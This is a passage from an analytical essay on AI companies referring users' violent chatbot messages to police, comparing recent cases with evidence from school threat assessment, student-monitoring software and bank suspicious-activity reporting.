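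Anthropic had reason to worry about its staff's safety. Days after the rifle messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Boguslaw, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the company also keeps a list of "persons of interest" and follows their behaviour over time, and that several people in incidents it reported to the police were already on the list. Reporting a weak threat to the police may later help show that someone's behaviour is getting worse, but it also means that a stupid joke can stay on file with both the company and the police.

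On 24 November, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, who disliked Claude's answers, wrote that he would visit Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would send explosives by freight. 김 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that Anthropic immediately gave the FBI the message and his user information. The FBI contacted the South Korean police, who traced him through his IP address.

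Officers reached the South Korean man's flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). He told them he had sworn at Claude as a joke. Prosecution may still be possible, since Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that the authorities were considering whether his messages were criminal.

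If Anthropic did report him immediately, nearly all of the eight-day delay came afterwards, as the case passed between two countries. He was about 9,000 kilometres away, too far to reach the building that afternoon, but a parcel from him could have arrived within the eight days.

| Person reported | Delay | What police found | Result by the latest report | Was an attack averted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
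| Florida analyst (OpenAI) | About two months from the first chats to the arrest | A stalking victim with saved messages | Guilty plea and probation | Possibly |
| Florida diary user (Anthropic) | At most four days from the gun message to the arrest | Her statement that Claude was a diary | Felony charge | Feared, with no public proof of preparation |
| San Francisco user with the rifle claim (Anthropic) | Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning before police heard | Nothing made public | No arrest or charge | Feared, and he says he was joking |
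| South Korean user (Anthropic) | Eight days from the threat to the visit | No explosives | Case closed, possible charges under review | Feared, and police saw no danger |

These cases reached courts or newspapers, so they are a poor guide to referrals in general. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the Bonita Springs conversation as at least the third with Claude to reach police since August. Most of the people OpenAI reported have never appeared in the news, perhaps because officers found nothing or quietly helped someone.

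### The tips before the Parkland shooting

A good report can reach the right agency and still fail to prevent an attack. The FBI had received two tips about Nikolas Cruz before he killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018, aged 19.

In September 2017 a video blogger in Mississippi told the FBI about a YouTube comment that read "Im going to be a professional school shooter." The commenter's username was "nikolas cruz". Agents interviewed the blogger and searched their databases but could not identify the commenter, and they closed the case in October.

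On 5 January 2018 a woman who knew Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. She described his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing posts, and said she feared he would get into a school and start shooting. The employee who took the call found the closed YouTube case and discussed the new tip with a supervisor, and they closed the new tip too. The FBI later admitted that under its own rules the tip should have gone to its Miami office as a possible threat to life. Nobody in Miami saw it in the 40 days before the attack.

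The sheriff's office in Broward County, which includes Parkland, had also missed a warning. In November 2017 a caller told the office that Cruz was collecting guns and knives and might become a school shooter. A deputy wrote no report and told the caller to try neighbouring Palm Beach County, where Cruz had moved.

A company referral would probably have solved the problem with the YouTube comment, because an AI company can often supply a phone number or a billing address. It would not have prevented the mistake in January. That caller told the FBI the teenager's name, what weapons he had and what target she feared he would attack, which is more than reviewers can usually learn from a chat. The older report should have made hers more alarming, because two unconnected people had now warned about the same teenager, but the employees closed both reports.

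The tip line received more than a million calls and online messages a year, and its staff had to dismiss nearly all of them. OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter add little to that. But companies that lower their thresholds will report more jokes, and officers who have repeatedly been sent out to investigate jokes may respond more slowly to later reports. A company could at least telephone to check that a local officer has its report and knows why reviewers were worried.

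In 2022 the American government agreed to pay $127.5 million to survivors and victims' families over the FBI's failures.

### The harm of a mistaken report

Sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis can end in a death. The Washington Post counted fatal police shootings in the United States for a decade and found signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. That figure is not the risk of an ordinary visit, because it leaves out the many visits that harm nobody. Deputies in Bonita Springs, for example, took the diary user into custody without incident.

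Still, police do sometimes kill people because of a false report. In 2017 a hoax caller told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage, and gave them a stranger's address. An officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, an unarmed man who had come to the door. A hoaxer could also use someone else's chatbot account, for example by typing a bomb threat on a flatmate's open laptop. The internet address may lead police to the right flat, but it doesn't show who typed the threat.

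Mental health teams could handle some referrals more gently, as the 21 American prosecutors have suggested. Denver sends a clinician and a paramedic to certain emergency calls instead of police. *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises reduced crime* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) found that reports of targeted minor crimes fell by 34% in the areas the programme served. But the teams do not take calls that involve weapons or violence, which would rule out most of what AI companies refer. Sending a clinician with an officer may be more realistic for Craig, the invented man who threatens his former girlfriend.

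A person can also spend months in jail over words he never meant. In 2013 Justin Carter, a Texas teenager, argued with someone on Facebook about a video game and wrote that he would shoot up a kindergarten. His family said he had followed it with "lol" and "jk". A stranger in Canada reported the comment. Carter stayed in jail for several months because his family could not pay his $500,000 bail. An anonymous donor eventually paid it, and the case ended five years later with a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported spent 54 days in custody.

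A report may do lasting harm to people even after the police clear them. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (Hill, 2022) describes a San Francisco father who photographed his son's swollen groin for a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, which held more than ten years of emails, contacts and photographs.

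A criminal case can also help keep people safe. In the Florida stalking case, the charges let a judge impose monitoring, treatment and a weapons ban without sending the man to prison. That outcome was probably better than a long sentence or a quiet ban from ChatGPT would have been, but it depended on evidence that he had stalked a real person. Prosecutors who have only a chat have a weaker case, both legally and morally.

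### Who bears the errors

Mistakes will affect some users more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that software trained on common sets of labelled tweets was up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The study covered offensive language, so the effect on flags for violence could be smaller or larger. But any such bias would do more harm once police respond to a report, because American police kill Black people at more than twice the per capita rate of white people.

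Human reviewers can correct some of this. People labelling tweets were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. OpenAI and Anthropic could tell their reviewers the probable dialect of a conversation and measure whether this changes their decisions.

The consequences of a report also depend on the user's country. The police in Namyangju searched the man's home, accepted that he posed no danger and left. In a country where police beat suspects, the same joke could have led to a beating. A company that sends cases abroad through the FBI may have no say in what happens next, and its published threshold is the same for users in both places.

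Victims may also get unequal protection. The woman who threatened a sheriff's office was in custody within days, while about two months passed between the first chats about the ex-girlfriend and the first visit to her. The comparison is rough because different companies handled the two cases and the analyst's early messages may not have been threatening. A regulator would want to know whether threats against police officers and AI executives generally get a faster response than threats against women at home.

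### Users who stop confiding or leave

The Bonita Springs arrest may lead other people who use Claude as a diary to keep their worst thoughts to themselves. The closest good evidence comes from medicine. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 Californian teenagers to hear a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

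| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Willing to return |
|---|---:|
| Promised it without exceptions | 72% |
| Promised it with exceptions | 62% |
| Did not mention it | 53% |

The exceptions reduced trust somewhat, but teenagers still responded better to an honest, limited promise of privacy than to no mention of it. Chatbot companies could likewise tell users plainly what they do and don't report. But the experiment measured what teenagers said they would do after hearing an imaginary appointment, and chatbot users who have always assumed complete privacy may react more strongly to learning about the exceptions.

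Surveillance also seems to discourage harmless curiosity. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Visits fell by roughly 20–30% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the American government monitored the internet. Public interest in terrorism may have dropped for other reasons, but Penney did not find the same pattern in the groups of articles he used for comparison. Nearly all the readers of the terrorism articles must have been harmless, as are nearly all the people who ask ChatGPT about Columbine.

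The effect of a user's silence depends on what the chatbot would have replied. If the chatbot would have calmed Craig and persuaded him to leave his former girlfriend alone, his silence makes her less safe. If it would have encouraged him, as ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Jesse Van Rootselaar, she may be safer. In either case, the police lose a possible warning.

Some users will move to a service that reports nobody, or to a model on their own computer. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied a similar move in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* After Reddit acted against two large communities, one for Donald Trump's supporters and one for "incels" (men who blame women for their lack of sex), members set up their own websites. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the remaining users on the Trump supporters' site wrote more hostile posts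 and showed more signs of radicalisation. Strict reporting might similarly reduce the number of people who discuss violence with chatbots but make the most committed of them harder to find.

Moving to another service takes some effort, however, and many people don't bother. Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after her ban. The Oklahoma man who threatened to bring his pistol to Anthropic's office still uses Claude, and told the San Francisco Standard that the company "did what it was supposed to do" when it reported him, according to The San Francisco Focal.

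## Evidence from threat assessment in schools

American schools have used threat assessment since the early 2000s, and researchers have followed tens of thousands of their cases. No AI company has published anything comparable. Schools also face much the same problem as a chatbot company, because both learn that someone has said something violent and must decide how worried to be.

The best-studied method is the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed in 2001. Cornell has led or co-written most of the research on how well the guidelines work, and discloses a financial interest in them.

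### How a school team handles a threat

A team usually includes a principal or assistant principal, a police officer who works with the school, and a psychologist or counsellor. It starts work when somebody reports a threat. Cornell (2020), in *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)*, sets out five steps:

1. The team finds out exactly what happened, usually by interviewing the student, the intended victim and any witnesses. If the student did not express an intent to harm anyone, there was no threat.
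2. The team tries to resolve the threat as "transient", meaning a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger with no lasting intent behind it. A convincing explanation or apology closes the case.
3. If the team cannot do this, or is unsure, it treats the threat as "substantive". It protects and warns the intended victim, contacts both sets of parents and tries to settle the dispute. A threat to hit or fight someone is "serious", and the team resolves it at this step.
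4. A threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone is "very serious". A mental health professional interviews the student, and the police look for signs of planning. The school may suspend the student for a few days while the team writes a safety plan.
5. The team puts the plan into effect, stays in contact with the student and revises the plan if it isn't working.

In *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works*, Cornell (2025) illustrates the categories with four versions of one case. In each, two students tell a teacher that a boy called Ben said he was going to kill a classmate, Caleb. If Ben was talking about a video game and Caleb confirms it, there was no threat. If Ben was angry about a basketball game, is sorry, and witnesses support his account, the threat was transient. If he says he won't kill anyone but expects a fight if Caleb keeps taunting him, the threat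 is serious. The threat is very serious in the last version, where Ben denies everything but the school's police officer knows that the boys belong to rival gangs and has heard a rumour that Ben has a gun.

Ben's reported words are the same in all four cases. The team can tell the cases apart only because it can question Ben, Caleb and the witnesses, and because the officer knows about the gangs, whereas an OpenAI reviewer would have only the chat.

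According to a questionnaire from the training workshop, reprinted in the Virginia Youth Violence Project's *Threat Assessment Research Publications*, staff should not assess a student merely for writing an essay about a violent event. They also should not promise a student that the interview is confidential.

Judging whether a threat is transient or substantive is difficult, even with interviews. Cornell reports that raters agreed 70% of the time in a study of 844 cases from 339 Virginia schools, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Company reviewers who have only a transcript would probably agree less often.

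### Who knew about school attacks beforehand

Threat assessment relies on people hearing about attacks in advance and reporting them. A 2002 study by the US Secret Service and the Department of Education covered 37 school attacks by 41 attackers between 1974 and 2000. More than three-quarters of the attackers had told someone, usually a friend or classmate, of their interest in attacking the school (reported in the Virginia Youth Violence Project's collection). Adults rarely knew of the plan, although nearly all the attackers had worried an adult in some other way.

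A second study, published in 2019, covered 41 attacks between 2008 and 2017. The Secret Service had enough information to examine the backgrounds of 35 attackers, and 27 of them (77%) had threatened their targets or told others of their intentions. Many of the people who saw or heard these warnings did nothing. Some were afraid, and some did not believe the attacker or thought they had talked him out of it. Others misjudged when or where the attack would happen. James Cody Bryant would fit this pattern if, as alleged, he tried to dissuade the Tumbler Ridge attacker and told nobody.

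In 2021 the Secret Service published a study of 67 school attack plots stopped between 2006 and 2018. The plots involved 100 current or former students. Friends and classmates were again the people most likely to have seen or heard the plotters' messages, and this time someone told an adult or the police. School police officers helped report or respond to the plot in nearly a third of the cases.

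Together, the studies make a good case for encouraging students to speak up. They do not show how much danger a student who talks about an attack poses, because none included a comparison group of students who said similar things but never attacked anyone. More than two-thirds of the attackers in the 2002 study felt bullied, for example, but so do many children who never hurt anyone. The FBI and the Secret Service both concluded that a checklist of attackers' characteristics would pick out too many harmless students.

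The great majority of student threats are not followed by a fatal shooting. Cornell and Lovegrove (2012), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*, cite a national report of about 482,000 student threats of physical attack in the 2007–08 school year, about 20,000 of which involved a weapon. Cornell counts 22 American schools that had a fatal shooting in 2024. If the annual number of threats had stayed the same, and one recorded threat had preceded the shooting at each of those schools, about one threat in 22,000 would have been followed by a fatal shooting.

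Most plots come to light because someone talks, so the study of averted plots would miss a student who planned an attack alone and then lost interest. It therefore can't show what share of plotters keep quiet. It is also impossible to know how many of the 67 plots would have ended in an attack.

### The randomised trial

Cornell, Korrie Allen and Xitao Fan published a randomised trial of the guidelines in 2012. They took the 40 schools of one Virginia school system and used a coin toss to choose 20 whose teams would attend a one-day workshop at the start of the school year. The other 20 carried on as before and received the training a year later. During the year the schools identified 201 students who had made threats, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the others. These are the results from the Virginia Youth Violence Project's reprint:

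| What happened to the student | Trained schools | Other schools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Received counselling | 56% | 25% |
| School met the parents | 75% | 55% |
| School notified the victim's parents | 79% | 81% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

A single day of training seems to have made schools much less punitive and more likely to offer help. It made no significant difference to how often they notified the victim's parents, which schools usually did with or without the training.

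The benefit for counselling is smaller than some summaries imply. Cornell writes that students in the trained schools were about four times more likely to receive counselling, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. The percentages in the table show that they were a little more than twice as likely to receive it. The principals who filled in the forms also knew whether their school had received the training, and "counselling" covered almost any mental health service. Suspensions and transfers are harder to misreport, so those results are more convincing.

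The trial could not show whether the guidelines prevent violence. Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, too few for Cornell and his co-authors to compare the groups. If the guidelines halved that rate, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 1,300 students who had made threats in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An effect on shootings would be almost impossible to detect, because at the 2024 rate the trial's 40 schools together would have about one fatal shooting every 148 years.

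Other studies compared schools that had chosen the guidelines with schools that had not. In one, long-term suspensions fell by 52% in 23 high schools that adopted the guidelines and stayed the same in 26 that did not. Recorded bullying fell by 79% in the first group, but those schools had started with more than four times as much of it as the others. An unusually bad year is often followed by a better one whatever a school does, so the guidelines may explain only part of the drop. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of what happens after schools assess a threat, cites a 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools which found that greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions.

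### How often students carry out their threats

Virginia required threat assessment teams in all its public schools from 2014. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) evaluated the results. In 2017–18 the schools recorded more than 12,000 cases, apparently without a serious injury. In about 97% of cases the student made no attempt to carry out the threat. But 60% of the cases concerned students who had threatened only themselves, so the 97% figure is limited evidence about violence towards others.

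Other studies have produced very different rates:

| Cases studied | Number of cases | Share with an attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomised trial, Virginia | 201 | 3.5% (threats carried out) |
| Virginia, 339 schools | 844 | 2.5% |
| Virginia, all public schools, 2017–18 | More than 12,000 | About 3% |
| Cornell's 2025 figures | 9,876 | 5% |
| A smaller study in Daviess's review | 621 | 17% |
| Two large studies in Daviess's review | Thousands in each | About 10% |

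Part of the difference must come from what researchers count. An "attack" can be a punch in a corridor, and a principal may never hear about a weekend fight. In one of the two large studies, which covered 166 schools in five states, students attempted violence in 234 cases. School staff or others stopped 57, and seven of the rest caused a serious injury. Cornell reports serious injuries after 38 of 9,876 threats, and no shootings or deaths.

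The teams' classifications help identify the more dangerous students. In the two large studies, students attempted violence in about 30% of very serious cases, 22% to 33% of serious ones and 7% to 8% of transient ones. The rate for very serious cases is high given that the team should have warned the victim and written a safety plan in each one, and it might have been higher without these measures.

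The rate of attempted violence for transient threats is more worrying than it looks, because most threats are transient. Daviess concludes that the teams had correctly classed most of the students who attempted violence as substantive threats, but a rough estimate puts the share closer to half. In Florida in 2021–22, teams classed about 64% of 22,307 cases as transient, 13% as serious, 5% as very serious and the rest as no threat. If the rates from the two large studies applied to these cases, and nobody in the last group attempted violence, between 44% and 55% of the attempts would have come from students whose threats the teams had classed as transient.

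Most of these attempts would have been fights, and a student who makes a harmless threat can later start an unrelated fight. Still, a team that can interview everyone involved may clear about half of the students who later attempt violence. AI companies should expect their reviewers to miss many dangerous users too, probably a larger share.

A team can also misjudge a student who goes on to kill. In 2013, a student at a Denver-area high school killed a fellow student and then himself. The school had assessed him as a low-level risk despite a long history of threats. Daviess attributes the failure to the team overlooking some of the available information and not following up sufficiently on its safety plan.

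Schools vary widely in how they carry out threat assessment. Cornell and Maeng found that 24% of Virginia schools reported no formal threat assessments in 2017–18, and 13% reported that their team had never met. Some small schools may have had no threats, but others probably had a team that did not function. A company could likewise publish a review process that its staff seldom have time to follow.

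Schools involve the police in these decisions but seldom turn to them to punish students. Officers served on all the Virginia teams, yet only 5% of cases led to criminal charges and 1% to an arrest. Teams assessed Black students more often than White students, but Cornell and Maeng found no racial gap in the suspensions, expulsions or police action that followed. This suggests that careful review can stop an initial bias from growing, though it doesn't undo the extra suspicion that led to Black students being assessed more often.

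### Anonymous tip lines

Most threats never reach a school team. In a survey of 3,756 high school students that Cornell and Lovegrove cite, 12% recalled being threatened at school in the previous month, but schools heard about only 26% of the threats. Many states and districts have therefore set up tip lines, which let students report a concern by phone, app or website without giving their names. In a national survey from 2018–19, about half of American public middle and high schools had one.

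The largest published study of such tips, by Elyse Thulin and colleagues (*Pediatrics*, 2024), examined about 18,000 sent by students in one southeastern state over four years. The students used the Say Something reporting system, which the charity Sandy Hook Promise runs. About one tip in ten mentioned a gun. According to the system's records, the tips prevented six planned school attacks and led to more than a thousand mental health interventions.

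The count of mental health interventions is probably more reliable, because it is easier to confirm that someone saw a counsellor. The six attacks are as hard to verify as the plots in the Secret Service's 2021 study. The tip line study also had no comparison group of similar schools without a tip line, where students might have told a teacher instead.

A tip differs from a software flag because a person has already decided that the remark was worrying. That person may know the student's sense of humour, or may have seen a gun. But students can send malicious or mistaken tips, and even a good tip does not help if the people who receive it close the case, as the FBI did before the Parkland shooting.

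### Software that scans students' accounts

Thousands of American school districts also use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert, which searches what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence, self-harm or bullying. This is much more like scanning chatbot conversations than a tip line is, because students are often alone when they type and nobody has reported them.

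In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell online monitoring of students. Ten described using AI to flag students' activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who review the flags. Twelve monitored students 24 hours a day, including outside school. Two offered a crisis response in which company staff could decide to contact the police. O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether these services work.

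Error rates are also hard to find because the companies do not publish them. The Associated Press obtained some for Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms over homework. In one photography class, Gaggle wrongly suspected nudity in students' pictures, and the students could prove the mistake only because some had kept copies of the deleted files.

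Even if a third of the alerts in Lawrence were worth a school's attention, a search for future attackers would probably be far less precise, because the alerts covered many kinds of problem and an "issue" could be a sad message or a rude photograph. Officials there say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but nobody has counted the threats it missed. Even if all the detected threats fell within the same ten months, they would make up only a few per cent of the alerts.

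*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the *Seattle Times*, found that Gaggle issued alerts about roughly 10% of students in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, and about one in four at the district's arts school. One student there had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene, which would not be grounds for an assessment under Cornell's training. A counsellor in the district defended even the false alarms as a chance to get to know a student.

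In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends on her school account. They had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that she was strip-searched and could not speak to them until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

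A team following Cornell's steps could have asked the girl and her friends what she meant, and probably would have classified the threat as transient and closed the case quickly. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment", but the company's intentions did little to help the girl once her school had the alert.

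Another of Lurye's cases resembles a referral from an AI company even more closely. A girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. The report reached local officers much faster than some referrals from OpenAI and Anthropic, which left little time for anyone to find out that she was joking.

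Alerts can have serious consequences even when no one is arrested. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities had a child examined in hospital against the child's will, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those examinations may have saved lives and others were probably frightening and unnecessary, but the published figures do not separate the two.

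Current and former students in Lawrence sued their school district in August 2025. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, they allege that it conducts "drag-net searches" of students who are not suspected of anything. The Fourth Amendment binds public schools but not OpenAI.

### What AI companies can borrow

AI companies can copy how the school model matches its response to the risk. Under Cornell's guidelines, a team that doubts a student's explanation protects the possible victim and keeps investigating, and most cases end without an arrest. OpenAI has few options between banning a user and calling the police. More options would help in a case like that of Martin, the hypothetical warehouse worker, if his messages were worrying but did not meet the referral threshold.

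The chatbot itself could ask some of Cornell's standard interview questions, such as "What did you mean when you said/did that?" and what the student is going to do now. ChatGPT could ask Martin both questions seconds after he writes that his supervisor "won't see it coming", and a reviewer could read his answers with the rest of the conversation. Someone who was joking would often clear himself this way without involving the police. But a determined attacker could lie, and there would be no witness like Caleb to contradict him. The method would therefore be safer for deciding whom to look at more closely than for clearing people.

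A school can also follow up, because staff see the student the next morning, can telephone the parents and can notice if things get worse. Cornell opposes automatic suspensions partly because a school can't supervise or help a student it has sent away. A ban from ChatGPT has the same drawback, as the second Tumbler Ridge account showed, although it may also deprive the user of help with planning violence. The school studies do not show which effect is greater, because the trial measured how schools responded to threats and could not measure later violence.

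The published rates of violence from school threat assessment don't apply to AI companies, because a school team starts with a student who has already alarmed somebody, while a company searches among all its users. The company's precision is likely to be even worse than Gaggle's in Lawrence.

A company could try to pass a teenager's case to a school threat assessment team instead of handling it alone. Cornell reports that 85% of American schools say they have one. For Jonas, the invented 16-year-old who keeps asking about Columbine, that could mean a talk with a counsellor who knows him. But OpenAI may not know which school he attends, and his classmates could find out about something he thought was private. The school might also call the police at once, as in Tennessee. Many of the people companies worry about are adults or have left school, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker had. For Martin,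 a company has no equivalent team to call unless his local police or former employer runs one.

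## Evidence from financial-crime reporting

A school team assesses a few students and can interview them. Banks search enormous numbers of payments for signs of crime, a scale closer to that of a chatbot company. Since 1996, American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government when they suspect that a transaction involves crime.

### How a bank decides to file a report

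Suppose Rosa, a café owner, deposits $9,500 in cash on three Fridays in a row. Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious, so some criminals split large sums into smaller deposits, which is itself illegal. Rosa's deposits trigger an alert because the bank's software has a rule for repeated deposits just under the limit. Other software compares payments with the customer's past behaviour and that of similar customers.

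An analyst opens the alert, sees that the café usually takes in about $9,500 a week, and closes it. If Rosa were a student with no job, the analyst would probably open a case, go through her records and perhaps ask where the money came from. The bank would then decide whether to file a report.

Banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Under the rules described in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must file a report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer designed it to evade the reporting rules. Other grounds include money from crime and unusual transactions for which the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank doesn't have to identify a crime,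 so this standard is far lower than OpenAI's, which requires an "imminent and credible" risk.

The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the suspicious facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. If the matter can't wait, the regulations also require the bank to telephone the police.

Federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, but the bank may still discuss the facts behind it. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), regulators confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may ask a customer about the source of funds or explain that suspected fraud has delayed a payment. An AI company could likewise ask Martin, the invented warehouse worker, what he meant without telling him whether it had contacted the police.

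The law also protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must have a good-faith suspicion to receive this protection. The court in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997) required one, but the court in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) found no such requirement in the statute. Under the second reading, a bank faces almost no legal risk from reporting the wrong person.

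### How many reports the police use

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a trade group for large banks, is one of the few sources that cover alerts as well as reports. The 19 banks surveyed employed more than 14,000 people on this work. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives national figures for the United States, and the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* cover the British system.

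| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Alerts at 19 American banks, 2017 | About 16 million |
| SARs those banks filed | More than 640,000 |
| Share of SARs that led police to contact the bank, median | 4% |
| SARs from all American filers, fiscal year 2025 | 4.8 million |
| SARs about people under FBI investigation in five programmes, fiscal year 2025 | About 20,000 |
| SARs in the United Kingdom, April 2024 to March 2025 | 866,616 |
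| British SARs passed to counter-terrorism police | 1,101 |

The 19 banks filed about one report for every 25 alerts. If the 4% median applied to all their reports, the police would have contacted a bank about a report roughly once for every 600 alerts. That figure understates how much the police use the reports, because officers can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The banks also had a reason to publish unflattering numbers, since they want lighter rules.

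The FBI's 20,000 reports equal about 0.4% of a year's filings. That figure excludes every other police force and reports that will become useful in later years. The FBI's terrorism programme, the closest of the five to violent intent, had the weakest connection to bank reports. About 15% of its active investigations were linked to a SAR or a cash report, compared with 48% in the organised drug crime programme.

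FinCEN counted almost 64 million searches of its data in fiscal year 2025, but that count doesn't show how many searches found anything. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found a bank report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but banks also file more than 20 million cash reports a year, so anyone who runs a cash business is likely to have one. A better measure is the share of IRS investigations that *began* with a report to FinCEN, which was 11.7%. About nine in ten of these started from a SAR. According to the Cato Institute (2026), that share has fallen for four years in a row, though this could be because the IRS found more cases in other ways.

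FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 91% of those who query the data called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime. Investigators who had given up on the data would not have been in that group. FinCEN also warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

Better figures would require the police to record which reports helped. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that American law enforcement agencies generally don't do this, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports were useful. GAO also found that from 2014 to 2023 agencies opened only about 5.4% of cash reports through FinCEN's main portal (GAO). Cash reports don't require suspicion, so agencies probably open a larger share of suspicious activity reports (SARs).

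A British bank that suspects a payment may involve criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making it, which protects the bank from a charge of money laundering. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports 57,666 such requests in the year and a record £382.6 million denied to suspects. Denying suspects money is a concrete result, but the total doesn't show how much crime this prevented.

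Neither government can tell how much crime its system stops, even after several decades and millions of reports a year. A similar system for violent threats would be even harder to evaluate, because attacks are much rarer than money laundering.

### Why larger fines can make reports less useful

Defensive reporting means sending weak reports to avoid blame or penalties for not reporting. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a mathematical model of it. In the model, a bank checks a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report.

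In simplified notation, let *p* be the probability that a transaction is laundering, *d* the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, *L* the fine and *c* the cost of filing. A bank that cares only about money will report when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 100,000 transactions are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time.

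| Signal | Laundering | Legal | Share that is laundering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 89,100 | 0.1% |
| All transactions | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transactions, of which 10,800 look suspicious. Each report costs $1,000 to file, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. Reporting a suspicious transaction pays off once the fine for failing to report laundering exceeds $240,000, or somewhat more if the fine must also make it worthwhile for the bank to check transactions at all. With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, and the government can concentrate on them. Above about $17.8 million, reporting the ordinary transactions pays off too, so the bank reports all 100,000 and the government knows no more about where to look than if it had received no reports. In Takáts's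 model, successful prosecutions also fall back to the level expected without reports, while the bank and the government still pay for the paperwork.

Surprisingly, the model implies that fines should be lower when the crime is more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder and so uncovers more unreported cases. This raises *d*, so a smaller fine is enough to make the bank careful.

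The chance that someone discovers a missed warning of a mass shooting is close to 100%, because the police search the attacker's devices afterwards and the AI company may search for the attacker's account itself, as OpenAI did after Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge. If a missed attack would cost a company $100 million in fines and damages and a report costs $1,000, the company would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot with 500 million users, the people flagged by software had an average chance of about 1 in 1,100, well above that threshold. A company that sought only to minimize its expected costs would send the police roughly half a million reports, nearly all of them about harmless people.

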